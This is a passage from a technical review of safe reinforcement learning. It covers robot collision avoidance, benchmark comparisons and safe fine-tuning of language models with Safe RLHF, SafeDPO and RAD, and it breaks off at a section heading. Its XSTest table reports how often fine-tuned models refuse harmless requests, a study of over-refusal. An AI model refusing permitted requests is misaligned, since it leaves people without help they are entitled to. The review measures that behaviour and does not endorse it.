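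### A robotics team that judged CVaR too complex

Extra networks can seem simpler than a risk measure to engineers who have to build the whole system. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a Neuromeka robot arm that works close to people and has to avoid moving obstacles. They acknowledged that the risk measure CVaR is effective for rare but critical events, but left it for future work because distributional critics seemed complex to implement and the risk parameters would need tuning.

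The researchers chose P3O, a version of PPO with an exact penalty on cost above a limit, because it is simple to implement and close to ordinary PPO. The robot has four costs, each with its own limit. They cover collisions, contact with the space around the tool when contact is not allowed, moving the tool faster than 0.5 m/s, and moving a joint at more than 80% of its maximum speed.

The rest of the system is complex. An encoder compresses the camera's view of the workspace, and a decoder estimates which parts are occupied, including some hidden by the robot's arm. A safety critic predicts the risk of a collision. When the risk is low, a conventional controller moves the arm precisely, using the learned policy's output as a starting point. When the risk rises above 0.8, the learned policy takes over. The encoder, decoder and safety critic are trained first, on simulated data, and then stay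 fixed while P3O trains the policy.

Lee and colleagues therefore accepted several extra networks but rejected a CVaR objective. The robot needed the networks for specific jobs, such as interpreting camera data, and they could be trained separately. A distributional critic would have complicated the training of the policy itself. The choice was an engineering judgement, since they did not build a CVaR version for comparison.

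Their objection also does not apply to every form of CVaR. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula works with an ordinary critic, although the designers would still have had to choose the share α and collect enough bad episodes to learn from. CVaR applied to single steps would probably have done little more than tighten the limits on average cost, because all four costs are either 0 or 1.

### Time per action

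A trained agent has to choose each action before the next one is due. The table gives the average time this took in three projects. Because the hardware differs, the times show whether each system is fast enough for its task but can't be used to rank the methods by speed.

| System | Hardware | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| BCPPO, actor only | CPU | 0.66 ms |
| BCPPO, actor and five cost critics | CPU | 3.58 ms |
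| PS2-RL, vehicle | V100 | 0.34 ms |
| PS2-RL, drone with one limit | V100 | 0.62 ms |
| PS2-RL, drone with three limits | V100 | 0.82 ms |
| Collaborative robot, networks only | RTX 3060 | 1.3 ms |
| Collaborative robot, complete update | desktop PC with RTX 3060 | about 6 ms |

BCPPO does not need its critics after training, so the 3.58 ms figure matters only to a designer who wants to keep them as a warning system. Each critic adds about 0.6 ms but needs only about 82,000 multiplications, which a processor that does ten billion per second could finish in under 0.01 ms. Most of the delay is therefore probably software overhead from each network call, which a more efficient program could greatly reduce.

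PS2-RL takes 0.62 ms to compute an action, including simulating the recovery and solving the quadratic programme, which is well within the 20 ms between the drone's actions. With the hand-designed backup policy it took 0.65 ms, so the learned network added no measurable delay. But these times were measured on a V100, which is far too large and power-hungry for a small drone. An onboard processor could be up to 32 times slower with one limit, or 24 times slower with three, before the calculation took the whole 20 ms.

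Planning and denoising are slower because they need many network calls in sequence, each using the result of the one before. At BCPPO's 0.66 ms per call, ALGD's five denoising steps would take about 3.3 ms. A planner that runs six rounds of ten-step sequences needs 60 successive calls, even if it simulates all the sequences in a round at the same time. At the same speed, those calls would take about 40 ms, too long for a robot that acts every 20 ms. These are rough estimates, since the networks differ and a graphics processor could run them faster.

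However, a world model need not slow down the finished agent. SOOPER uses its model to train the policy between episodes, so while acting, the robot needs only the trained policy, the cautious policy and the cost critic used to choose between them. The version of SafeDreamer that does not plan while the robot acts has a similar advantage.

Lee and colleagues report that their collision-avoidance system needs about 60% less computation than a leading planner that runs on a graphics processor. The robot acts 50 times per second. Each update takes 6 ms, and the networks account for about a fifth of that time. Most of the rest is spent on communication, preparing the observations and calculating the arm's joint angles.

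The longest delays come from the separate process that prepares the camera data, which takes 7.9 ms on average but once took 72.3 ms. In 72.3 ms, a tool moving at the limit of 0.5 m/s travels 3.6 cm while the robot is still reacting to old camera data. A faster safety critic would not shorten this delay, so the designers would have to allow for it with a larger safety distance or a lower speed.

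## Comparisons on shared benchmarks

Extra networks are justified only if a simpler agent cannot perform as well. Most papers that propose a method test it against older ones, but they often change several things at once, so a better result may come from the base algorithm or its tuning rather than the safety mechanism.

### What would show that a simple method is comparable

To compare an ensemble of cost critics with a plain penalty, a designer should give both agents the same base algorithm, actor size and number of environment steps, so that only the safety mechanism differs. The designer should also spend equal computing time tuning each agent and test both at several cost limits, because rankings can reverse between limits of 10 and 25. The results should include both the mean cost and the tail of the cost distribution, such as the share of episodes over the limit and the average cost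 of the worst 10%.

The designer also needs to decide beforehand how much worse the simple method may be and still count as comparable, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal. Suppose the structured method has an average return of 24 and the simple one 23, with five seeds each and a standard deviation of 3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.4 to 5.4. If the designer had agreed to accept a loss of up to 2.4, a tenth of the return, this experiment couldn't show whether the simple method met that limit, since the true loss could be zero or twice the limit. With the same averages and spread, the designer would need about 37 seeds per method to bring the top of the interval down to 2.4. Most of the papers below use five, and one uses three.

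### How much a clean record proves

If an agent breaks a constraint in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

The approximation is good for n above about 30. After 100 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 violation-free episodes. Each zero that Lee and colleagues reported for their CVaR constraint came from ten episodes, so the true rate could be as high as 26%. For PS2-RL, Yun and colleagues ran 10,000 safe episodes, which puts the upper limit at 0.03%, although the mathematical proof is better evidence in that case.

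Estimating how often training produces a dangerous policy requires repeated training runs, not longer tests of each policy. If one run in five ends with a dangerous policy, there is a 33% chance that five runs with different seeds will produce none, however many episodes each policy is tested for. It takes 14 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in five fail.

Comparing two violation rates takes even more data than ruling one out. An experimenter needs about 2,300 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an agent that violates a constraint in 2% of episodes and one that does so in 1%.

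### CPO and the early benchmarks

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) was the first prominent rival to the Lagrangian method. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those close to the current policy and predicted to respect the limit. If there is none, it takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires note in their review of the field that when Ray and colleagues compared the methods on Safety Gym in 2019, the plain Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO did at least as well as more sophisticated methods. CPO is more principled in theory, but one likely reason for this result is that it relies on predicted costs, which can be wrong, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts λ using the costs that the agent actually incurs.

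The test compared two update rules, since CPO uses the same kinds of networks as a Lagrangian agent. The result is often taken as evidence that simpler methods are better, but the test did not evaluate safety layers or world models.

OmniSafe, a software library that Ji and colleagues published in 2024, made wider comparisons easier. Its results include both of the earlier CarGoal1 records that UCP's Lagrangian variant beat: 29.1 for RCE, which plans with an ensemble of learned models, and 22.1 for a version of TRPO that ends the episode when the agent breaks the constraint. RCE's 32% lead over TRPO is not clear evidence for elaborate structure, because the Lagrangian variant beat both without planning. That variant had quantile critics, so it was not quite an ordinary agent, but its base algorithm, SAC, also reuses past experience, unlike TRPO.

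### Lagrangian agents that reuse experience

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, tested such agents more broadly. They compared their own method with Lagrangian and PID versions of SAC and TD3, and with CVPO, an earlier method that also reuses experience. They used eight tasks, with five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. The table gives return / cost on PointGoal1 after 3 million steps.

| Method | Limit 25 | Limit 15 | Limit 5 |
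|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 20.6 / 21.3 | 17.5 / 11.7 | 17.6 / 5.1 |
| TD3-Lag | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.9 / 15.8 | 22.7 / 4.1 |
| CVPO | 26.8 / 24.9 | 26.4 / 17.8 | 25.8 / 7.3 |
| SAC-SGPC | 25.6 / 12.6 | 19.4 / 4.1 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| TD3-SGPC | 23.3 / 9.6 | 22.7 / 6.3 | 22.1 / 3.0 |

TD3-Lag lost only 3% of its return when the limit dropped from 25 to 5. In Spoor and colleagues' much longer runs, PPO-Lag lost most of its return when the limit dropped only to 10. Liu and colleagues also trained CPO and CUP, which do not reuse experience, for 3 million steps at a limit of 25. CPO's return was 7.1 and CUP's was 9.9, both less than half of TD3-Lag's.

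Latyshev and colleagues did not compare SPOWL, their world-model method, with an agent that reuses experience and aims for a very low cost without a world model. TD3-Lag with a cost limit of 5 is such an agent, and on PointGoal1 it comes within 16% of SPOWL's return. Much of SPOWL's lead over PPO-Lag on this task therefore probably came from reusing experience rather than from its world model.

The comparison across papers is only suggestive, because the tasks may not have been identical. On PointButton1, CVPO had a return of 32.4 at a cost of 25.1 in Liu and colleagues' tests, but a return of 10.1 at a cost of 53.6 in Latyshev and colleagues'. Tuning alone would hardly triple the return and halve the cost. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) warn in *SB-TRPO* that some researchers customise the environments, for instance by giving the robot more informative observations, which makes raw scores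 from different papers incomparable.

### A safety correction used only in training

Liu and colleagues' own method, SGPC, adds no network. During training, the program tries a handful of small random changes to each action the actor proposes, 15 for the speed-limit tasks and 63 for navigation. It also considers leaving the action alone. It then picks the change with the lowest value of

$$w\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_C(s,a+\Delta a)-d\big),$$

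where ‖Δa‖₁ is the total size of the change, w is a fixed weight and Q_C is the cost critic's prediction. Take w = 1 and an action whose predicted cost is 2 above the limit. Leaving it alone scores 2, while a change of size 0.3 that brings the excess down to 0.5 scores 0.8, so the program prefers the change. The actor's loss then includes a term that pulls its output towards the better action. The robot still executes whatever the actor proposes, so SGPC works like a safety layer that is present only during training.

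This pull has its own multiplier, μ, which rises whenever the program finds a better action and never falls. Unlike λ, μ therefore doesn't shrink while the agent is within the limit, so the pull acts at once if the agent exceeds it.

SGPC improved SAC greatly on some tasks. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, the return rose from 921 to 2,831 and the cost fell from 27.1 to 1.5. On CarGoal1 and PointButton1, the cost roughly halved, but the return fell by 9–10%. SAC-Lag was already close to the cost limit of 25 on both, so a designer who only needed to meet that limit would gain little from SGPC. With TD3, SGPC had lower costs on seven of the eight tasks and slightly or moderately lower returns on seven.

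Some of the largest differences come from single training runs. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag had an average cost of 195 with a standard deviation of 389, almost exactly what one would get if four of the five policies incurred no cost and the fifth broke the speed limit in 976 of its 1,000 steps. SAC-SGPC had no such failure, but one failure in five against none in five could easily be chance. SGPC also appears to have had a failed run on PointGoal1. Its return of 19.4 at a limit of 15 has a standard deviation of 10, about what one would expect if one policy in five had learned almost nothing.

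SAC-SGPC's cost on HalfCheetah is reported as 0.0 ± 0.0, but a single unsafe step in 500 episodes would round to the same figures. Even if no unsafe steps occurred in those episodes, the true violation rate could still be 0.6%.

### Tests with a cost limit of zero

Kanwar and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit makes no sense when any violation is catastrophic, and that such limits are partly a tuning device. By their estimate, the cost an agent must tolerate to make progress ranges from well below 1 on the speed-limit and Circle tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks. They therefore set the limit to zero and compared twelve methods on eight tasks, with five seeds of 20 million steps each.

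CPO does particularly poorly when the cost limit is zero. Any cost triggers the recovery step, so the robot learns to retreat to a corner without hazards. To earn a reward, it would have to pass through states where it sometimes makes mistakes, and CPO does not allow the cost to rise even temporarily. In the Lagrangian method, λ can only rise at this limit, and the result depends heavily on its starting value and how fast it grows.

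Their method, SB-TRPO, asks for less than CPO does. At each update, the program calculates two steps of limited size: Δ_r, which raises the return as much as possible, and Δ_c, which lowers the cost as much as possible. It then mixes them as (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c, with the smallest μ that still achieves a share β of the best possible cost reduction. If g_c is the gradient of the cost, this is

$$\mu=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{g_c\cdot\Delta_r-\beta\,g_c\cdot\Delta_c}{g_c\cdot\Delta_r-g_c\cdot\Delta_c}\right).$$

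Suppose Δ_c would lower the predicted cost by 2 and Δ_r would raise it by 1. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so μ = (1 + 1.5)/3 ≈ 0.83. If Δ_r itself lowered the cost by 1.6, μ would be zero and the agent could pursue reward alone. With β = 1, the method behaves like CPO.

SB-TRPO also uses no critics. It estimates the value of an action from the rewards and costs that followed, so it trains only the actor network. By that measure it is simpler than plain PPO. The table gives the average return and the share of episodes without any cost for six of the methods. The 2 in the first four task names marks the hardest level.

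| Method | PointGoal2 | PointButton2 | PointPush2 | CarCircle2 | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 68% | 1.9 / 47% | 0.43 / 79% | 7.5 / 99% | 49 / 98% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 / 47% | 3.2 / 18% | −0.47 / 59% | 8.7 / 86% | 40 / 57% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.11 / 79% | −0.72 / 62% | −0.65 / 78% | 13 / 81% | 21 / 33% |
| CPO | −1.5 / 86% | −3.2 / 76% | −1.6 / 77% | 0.96 / 99% | −3.8 / 99% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 / 34% | 9.9 / 15% | −0.29 / 66% | 8.4 / 96% | 20 / 88% |
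| P3O | 0.05 / 64% | −0.01 / 60% | 0.30 / 78% | 7.6 / 94% | 110 / 88% |

CPO got stuck, as the argument predicts. On all three tasks with the Point robot, it was often safe but ended further from its objective than it started. Kanwar and colleagues also measured the angle between each method's updates and the direction that would raise the return. For CPO the angle was mostly 90° or more, so most of its updates did not raise the return, whereas for SB-TRPO on CarCircle2 it was mostly 60–70°.

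Kanwar and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO consistently offers the best balance of safety and reward. This conclusion is fair for Goal and Button, where every other method in the table either broke the constraint in most episodes or obtained almost no reward. It is less convincing elsewhere. P3O was about as good on PointPush2, and on Swimmer it had more than twice SB-TRPO's return, with 88% of episodes safe. On Hopper, SB-TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS all kept 100% of episodes safe, and SB-TRPO had the lowest return of the three, at 860, although the differences are well within the spread between seeds.

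None of the twelve methods came close to meeting a hard constraint on the harder navigation tasks. On PointGoal2, SB-TRPO incurred a cost in a third of its episodes, with an average cost of 18. Its return of 2.4 was less than a tenth of plain PPO's in Ji and colleagues' tests on the same task. World models look much better on this task. In Latyshev and colleagues' tests, SafeDreamer had a return of 5.2 with a cost of 0, and SPOWL had a return of 13.7 with a cost of 4.8, both after only 5 million steps.

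These differences again confound the effect of the world model with that of reusing experience. On CarGoal2, the version of UCP with a separate budget for each kind of cost had a return of 5.2 at a total cost of 2.8 under one set of budgets, compared with SB-TRPO's return of 2.1 at a cost of 18. UCP also reuses experience but has no world model. We don't know how TD3-Lag would do on these tasks at a cost limit close to zero.

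### Long runs of unsafe steps

The figures so far in this section describe finished or nearly finished policies, but *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) examines safety during training. Ray and colleagues' cost rate treats a hundred brief mistakes the same as one violation lasting a hundred steps. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long violation is usually worse. A robot that keeps touching the edge of a forbidden area is learning where the edge is, while one that stays deep inside learns little and may do more damage.

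Eckel and colleagues' measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divided by the episode's length. They take the largest of these values in each batch of new episodes and average over batches. In a 1,000-step episode, a single run of 100 unsafe steps gives 0.1, whereas 100 separate unsafe steps give 0.001. They calculate EMCC for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches.

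Five methods were trained on three Safety Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps, with three seeds and a cost limit of 25. SAC-LB replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a smooth barrier function, and WCSAC adds a critic that estimates the variance of cost. The table shows the results for PointGoal1.

| Method | Cost rate in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final return | Final cost |
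|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.39 | −1.6 | 27.1 |
| CPO | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.4 | 42.6 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 25.7 | 57.1 |
| SAC-LB | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| WCSAC | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.34 | −5.1 | 42.0 |

The methods rank differently on the three measures of safety. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag had almost the same cost rate, but TRPO-Lag's worst batches contained episodes in which the robot spent over a third of the time in one continuous violation. At the end of training, SAC-Lag had the higher cost.

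EMCC has a bias that makes this contrast look larger than it is. TRPO-Lag and CPO collect ten or twenty episodes per batch, whereas the SAC methods collect one. Because EMCC takes the worst episode of each batch, a larger batch is more likely to produce a high value. If 5% of episodes contain a long violation, about 40% of ten-episode batches will contain at least one. It would be fairer to calculate EMCC over the same number of episodes for every method.

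A low EMCC can also be misleading. On Circle2D, a small task that Eckel and colleagues designed, the agent has to get close to the centre of a forbidden disc without entering the disc. TRPO-Lag learned to drive straight through it by the shortest route, so its violations were short, but it committed one in every episode. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost. A steady, low EMCC with a cost that stays above the limit means the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

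WCSAC, the only structured method of the five, had the lowest return and exceeded the cost limit on all three tasks. But Eckel and colleagues set it to control the CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, which gives only mild protection against rare disasters, and they did not test smaller fractions.

The final costs are less reliable than the training figures because they come from only ten episodes per seed. CPO's average cost in the table is 42.6, and its average over the worst half of the episodes is exactly twice that, 85.2, so the better half had no cost. Its cost rate of 0.01 over all of training corresponds to only about 10 per episode.

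### The same baseline in different hands

Eckel and colleagues' SAC-Lag had a cost of 57.1 on PointGoal1, more than twice the limit. Liu and colleagues' SAC-Lag had a cost of 21.3 on the same task with the same limit and less than a third of the training. On Hopper, the cost was 265 for Eckel and colleagues' version and 17 for Liu and colleagues'. Eckel and colleagues' settings specify only five network updates per episode, whereas SAC often makes one at every step, so λ may not have had time to rise far enough. A new method that beat one version of SAC-Lag by a wide margin might not beat the other.

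Authors have an obvious reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and they can do so without intending to be unfair. Suppose a paper tries five equally good settings of its own method, and each setting's average return over five seeds has a standard error of 1.3. The best of the five averages will be about 1.6 higher than the true return, purely by chance. A rival tested only with its default settings does not get this advantage. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds would remove it, but would not remove any advantage from having found a better setting.

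Kanwar and colleagues tried several values of β between 0.6 and 0.9 on two of their eight tasks, then used 0.75 on all eight. They ran the eleven rival methods with a standard library's default settings, except for the limit of zero. The search for β does not fully explain SB-TRPO's advantage, because they did not search on the other six tasks and the rivals mostly did worse than SB-TRPO did with any β tried. But SB-TRPO also solved for its update steps more precisely than CPO and TRPO-Lag did, with 50 iterations instead of 15 and less damping. Kanwar and colleagues did not test the rivals with these settings, nor did they test PPO-Lag with different starting values of λ, which they identify as critical.

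Moghimi and Ávila Pires set a better example. They retuned the OmniSafe baselines, which improved several of them, notably on the Button tasks. They also acknowledge that UCP still benefits from its distributional critics, which the baselines lack.

The problem is most serious when the baseline uses a fixed penalty, because its result depends almost entirely on the size of that penalty. The main tests of PS2-RL and the Minmax penalty both use such a baseline.

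### Changing only the networks or only the objective

It is easier to tell what matters when only one part of an agent changes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested the objective this way. Two of the agents in their CarGoal1 ablation had the same networks, inputs and training on random budgets, and differed only in the constraint. Limiting the excess over the budget instead of the mean cost reduced the number of over-budget episodes by about three quarters and the return by only 2%. SGPC similarly changes only the actor's loss and the multipliers.

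Kanwar and colleagues did the opposite. They kept SB-TRPO's update rule and added critics for reward and cost. The table gives return / cost.

| Version | PointButton2 | CarGoal2 | PointGoal2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without critics | 1.9 / 15 | 1.1 / 16 | 2.4 / 18 |
| With critics | 5.0 / 36 | 5.9 / 38 | 5.0 / 25 |

They argue that the reward critic learns quickly from frequent rewards, while the cost critic gets little information from rare violations, so the agent takes more risks. The extra networks also made each round of updates about 30 times slower, excluding the time the robot spends collecting experience. But the table does not show that critics are harmful. On PointGoal2 they doubled the return for 39% more cost, and a higher β might have brought that cost back down while keeping some of the extra return. The comparison uses a single value of β, so it does not show whether the critics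 improved the agent or only made it take more risk. For CPO and its relative C-TRPO, removing the critics had no clear effect.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to varying both the network and the objective. Their augmented Lagrangian stabilised a diffusion policy but did not consistently help SAC, so the value of an objective can depend on the network it trains. An experiment that changes only one of the two would not show this.

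No experiment covered here meets all the conditions for a fair comparison, which would test every combination of simple or structured network and mean-cost or tail-risk objective at several limits, with equal tuning and enough seeds to establish that two methods are equivalent. Many tests also compare only methods from the same family. For instance, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports that a shield with a learned backup policy reduces violations compared with similar methods built on DreamerV3, a world-model agent. This is useful to someone who has already chosen DreamerV3, but a designer deciding whether to use a world model at all would also need a comparison with TD3-Lag or a well-tuned penalty method.

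## Safe fine-tuning of language models

A few extra critics add almost nothing to the memory a simulated robot's agent needs. But a language model has billions of parameters, so each extra network of that size can take up much of the memory of a data-centre graphics processor, or of several. As in robotics, developers want the model to earn a reward (for helpful answers) without incurring a cost (for harmful text). A model that refuses every request is useless, as is a robot that stands still.

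### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The language model is the actor, each word or part of a word it produces is an action, and one response is an episode. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost function to this process.

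No simulator can return the reward or the cost of a sentence, so two further networks have to learn them. Annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels, by minimising

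$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), y₁ is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, so a cost of 2 corresponds to an estimated 88% probability that the response is unsafe.

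Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce such a hard constraint, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two. A limit on the average is especially weak here because the costs, unlike those in the robot tasks, can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −3, which meets the stricter limit even though the tenth response is harmful.

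Training needs six networks:

- the actor
- a frozen reference model, which is a copy of the actor from before training and serves to penalise the actor for drifting too far from it
- the reward model
- the cost model
- a reward critic
- a cost critic

The reward and cost models score only complete responses. The critics predict those scores from unfinished responses, so PPO can assign credit to individual words. Safe RLHF is therefore an ordinary Lagrangian agent with three extra networks. The reward and cost models replace a simulator, and the third network keeps the agent's language close to that of the original model.

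The actor, reward model and cost model had 7 billion parameters each. If the critics were the same size, the six networks would take up about 380 GB. This estimate allows 16 bytes for each parameter being trained, as for the robot's critics, and 2 bytes for each frozen one. The three networks being trained account for nearly 90% of the total.

### Results and fixed weights

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model with prompts designed to elicit harmful responses and added the successful prompts to the training data. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Humans and GPT-4 also rated the final model as more helpful. The improvement reflects the new data as well as the algorithm,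 so it does not show how much the multiplier contributed.

The Safe RLHF paper tested the multiplier more directly by replacing it with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The lowest and highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This is some evidence that adjusting the weight during training helps, although the best fixed weight could lie between the values tested.

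Human judgements of harm are also uncertain. Annotators comparing responses for safety agreed with one another only 66.53% of the time. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched the human safety labels in 85.83% of test cases. That accuracy matters because later studies often use a cost model to evaluate safety.

### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, train the actor directly on labelled pairs, without a reward model, a cost model or critics. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO relies on the fact that RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the reference model has a known best policy:

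$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and β the weight on the drift penalty. Rearranging this gives the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the actor's own probabilities can take the place of a reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, define the margin

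$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} .$$

DPO minimises the average of −log σ(m), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

To add safety, Kim and colleagues give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy never produces one. In a comparison between a safe and an unsafe response, the safe one must then always win. They therefore edit the data before training. If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is. If it is unsafe and the other is safe, the program swaps them. If both are unsafe, the program discards the pair. The loss is then

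$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(m-(h_l-h_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big],$$

where h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The extra setting Δ affects only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and it strengthens the updates from those pairs. The size of an update is proportional to σ(Δ − m), so for a pair with m = 1 it rises from 0.27 with Δ = 0 to almost 1 with Δ = 10.

*BSO* (2026) points out that Δ is a heuristic that does not follow from the original objective. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ leaves the best policy unchanged. That policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, so it already separates them from safe ones by an infinite margin. However, real training stops long before the margin becomes infinite. The share of safe responses stayed high for Δ from 0 to 20, but Δ = 50 made the model less helpful.

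The theory describes the best possible policy, and a network trained on about 27,000 pairs can fall well short of it. Kim and colleagues assume that the reference model has at least some minimum probability of responding safely to every prompt. But if both recorded responses to a prompt are unsafe, the program discards the pair, so the actor learns nothing from it about responding safely. SafeDPO also treats a mildly harmful response like a disastrous one and has no cost limit that a developer could relax.

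### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues used SafeDPO and Safe RLHF separately to fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter model. They judged safety in three ways on the main test data. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project classed about 97% of SafeDPO's responses as safe, and GPT-4 classed all of them as safe. Five human annotators judged two responses from each fine-tuned model to each of 100 questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.932 and 0.497 for Safe RLHF.

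With 200 responses per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in safety runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of Safe RLHF to 6 in favour of SafeDPO, if the responses are treated as independent. So the two methods could be equally safe, or either could be moderately safer. The annotators gave the starting model a much higher helpfulness score, 0.868, but a safety score of only 0.43. GPT-4 instead rated SafeDPO the most helpful, but Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours safe responses even when asked only about helpfulness.

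The methods differ clearly on XSTest, a separate test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts resemble harmful requests, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses. In the table, "DPO, filtered" is DPO trained without the pairs in which the preferred response is unsafe. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety.

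| Method | Safe prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, filtered | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 4% | 81.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful responses but fully or partly refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on the application. With only 200 unsafe prompts, even the perfect score is consistent with a true harmful-response rate of up to 1.5%. Kim and colleagues tested only one version of Safe RLHF here. A lower cost limit would probably have made it safer and more likely to refuse, so the table doesn't show which method would do better at the same refusal rate.

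Plain DPO trained on harmlessness preferences came close to Safe RLHF on both measures, and a difference of six prompts out of 200 is too small to show which is safer. The XSTest results suggest that much of Safe RLHF's safety comes from the preference data, though XSTest does not measure answer quality. Filtering the data was not enough, because the model also has to learn which responses to avoid.

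*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) claims that its own method gets significantly better results than SafeDPO, but acknowledges that SafeDPO trains only one model.

### RAD and stochastic dominance

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, keep the reward and cost models but replace the limit on average cost. Their method, RAD, uses first-order stochastic dominance to compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. For example, suppose 100 responses from each model are sorted from lowest cost to highest. If the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every position in the list, the trained model exceeds any given level of harm no more often than the reference model does.

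Dominance is a demanding standard. By this standard, route C in the three-route example is safer than A and B because it never has a cost. A and B cannot be ranked, because A has the lower cost in 95 of 100 positions and B has the lower cost in the other five.

RAD therefore uses a weaker condition. Let Q(q) be the cost at position q in the sorted list, with q running from 0 to 1. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa ,$$

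where κ is the required improvement and w(q) sets how much each position counts. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while putting all the weight on the last tenth of the list corresponds to CVaR over the worst 10%. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the condition.

The maximum includes improvements but leaves out positions where the cost has risen. Suppose the reference model has the costs of route B and the new model has those of route A. With all the weight on the worst tenth, half of those positions improve from 5 to 0 and the other half worsen from 5 to 100. RAD registers an average improvement of 2.5, although the CVaR has risen from 5 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that risk is guaranteed to fall only if such increases vanish, and say that they typically approach zero near the end of training. With equal weights, any model that lowers the average cost by κ meets the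 condition, so this version is no stricter than a limit on the mean.

The training signal needs no extra network. The program sorts a batch of responses by cost and gives each one a bonus based on its rank. With the CVaR weights, a response outside the worst tenth can receive the full bonus, while the most harmful one receives almost none. Unlike CVaR itself, the bonus depends only on rank, so it does not reflect how large the worst cost in a batch is.

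### How safe and helpful RAD was

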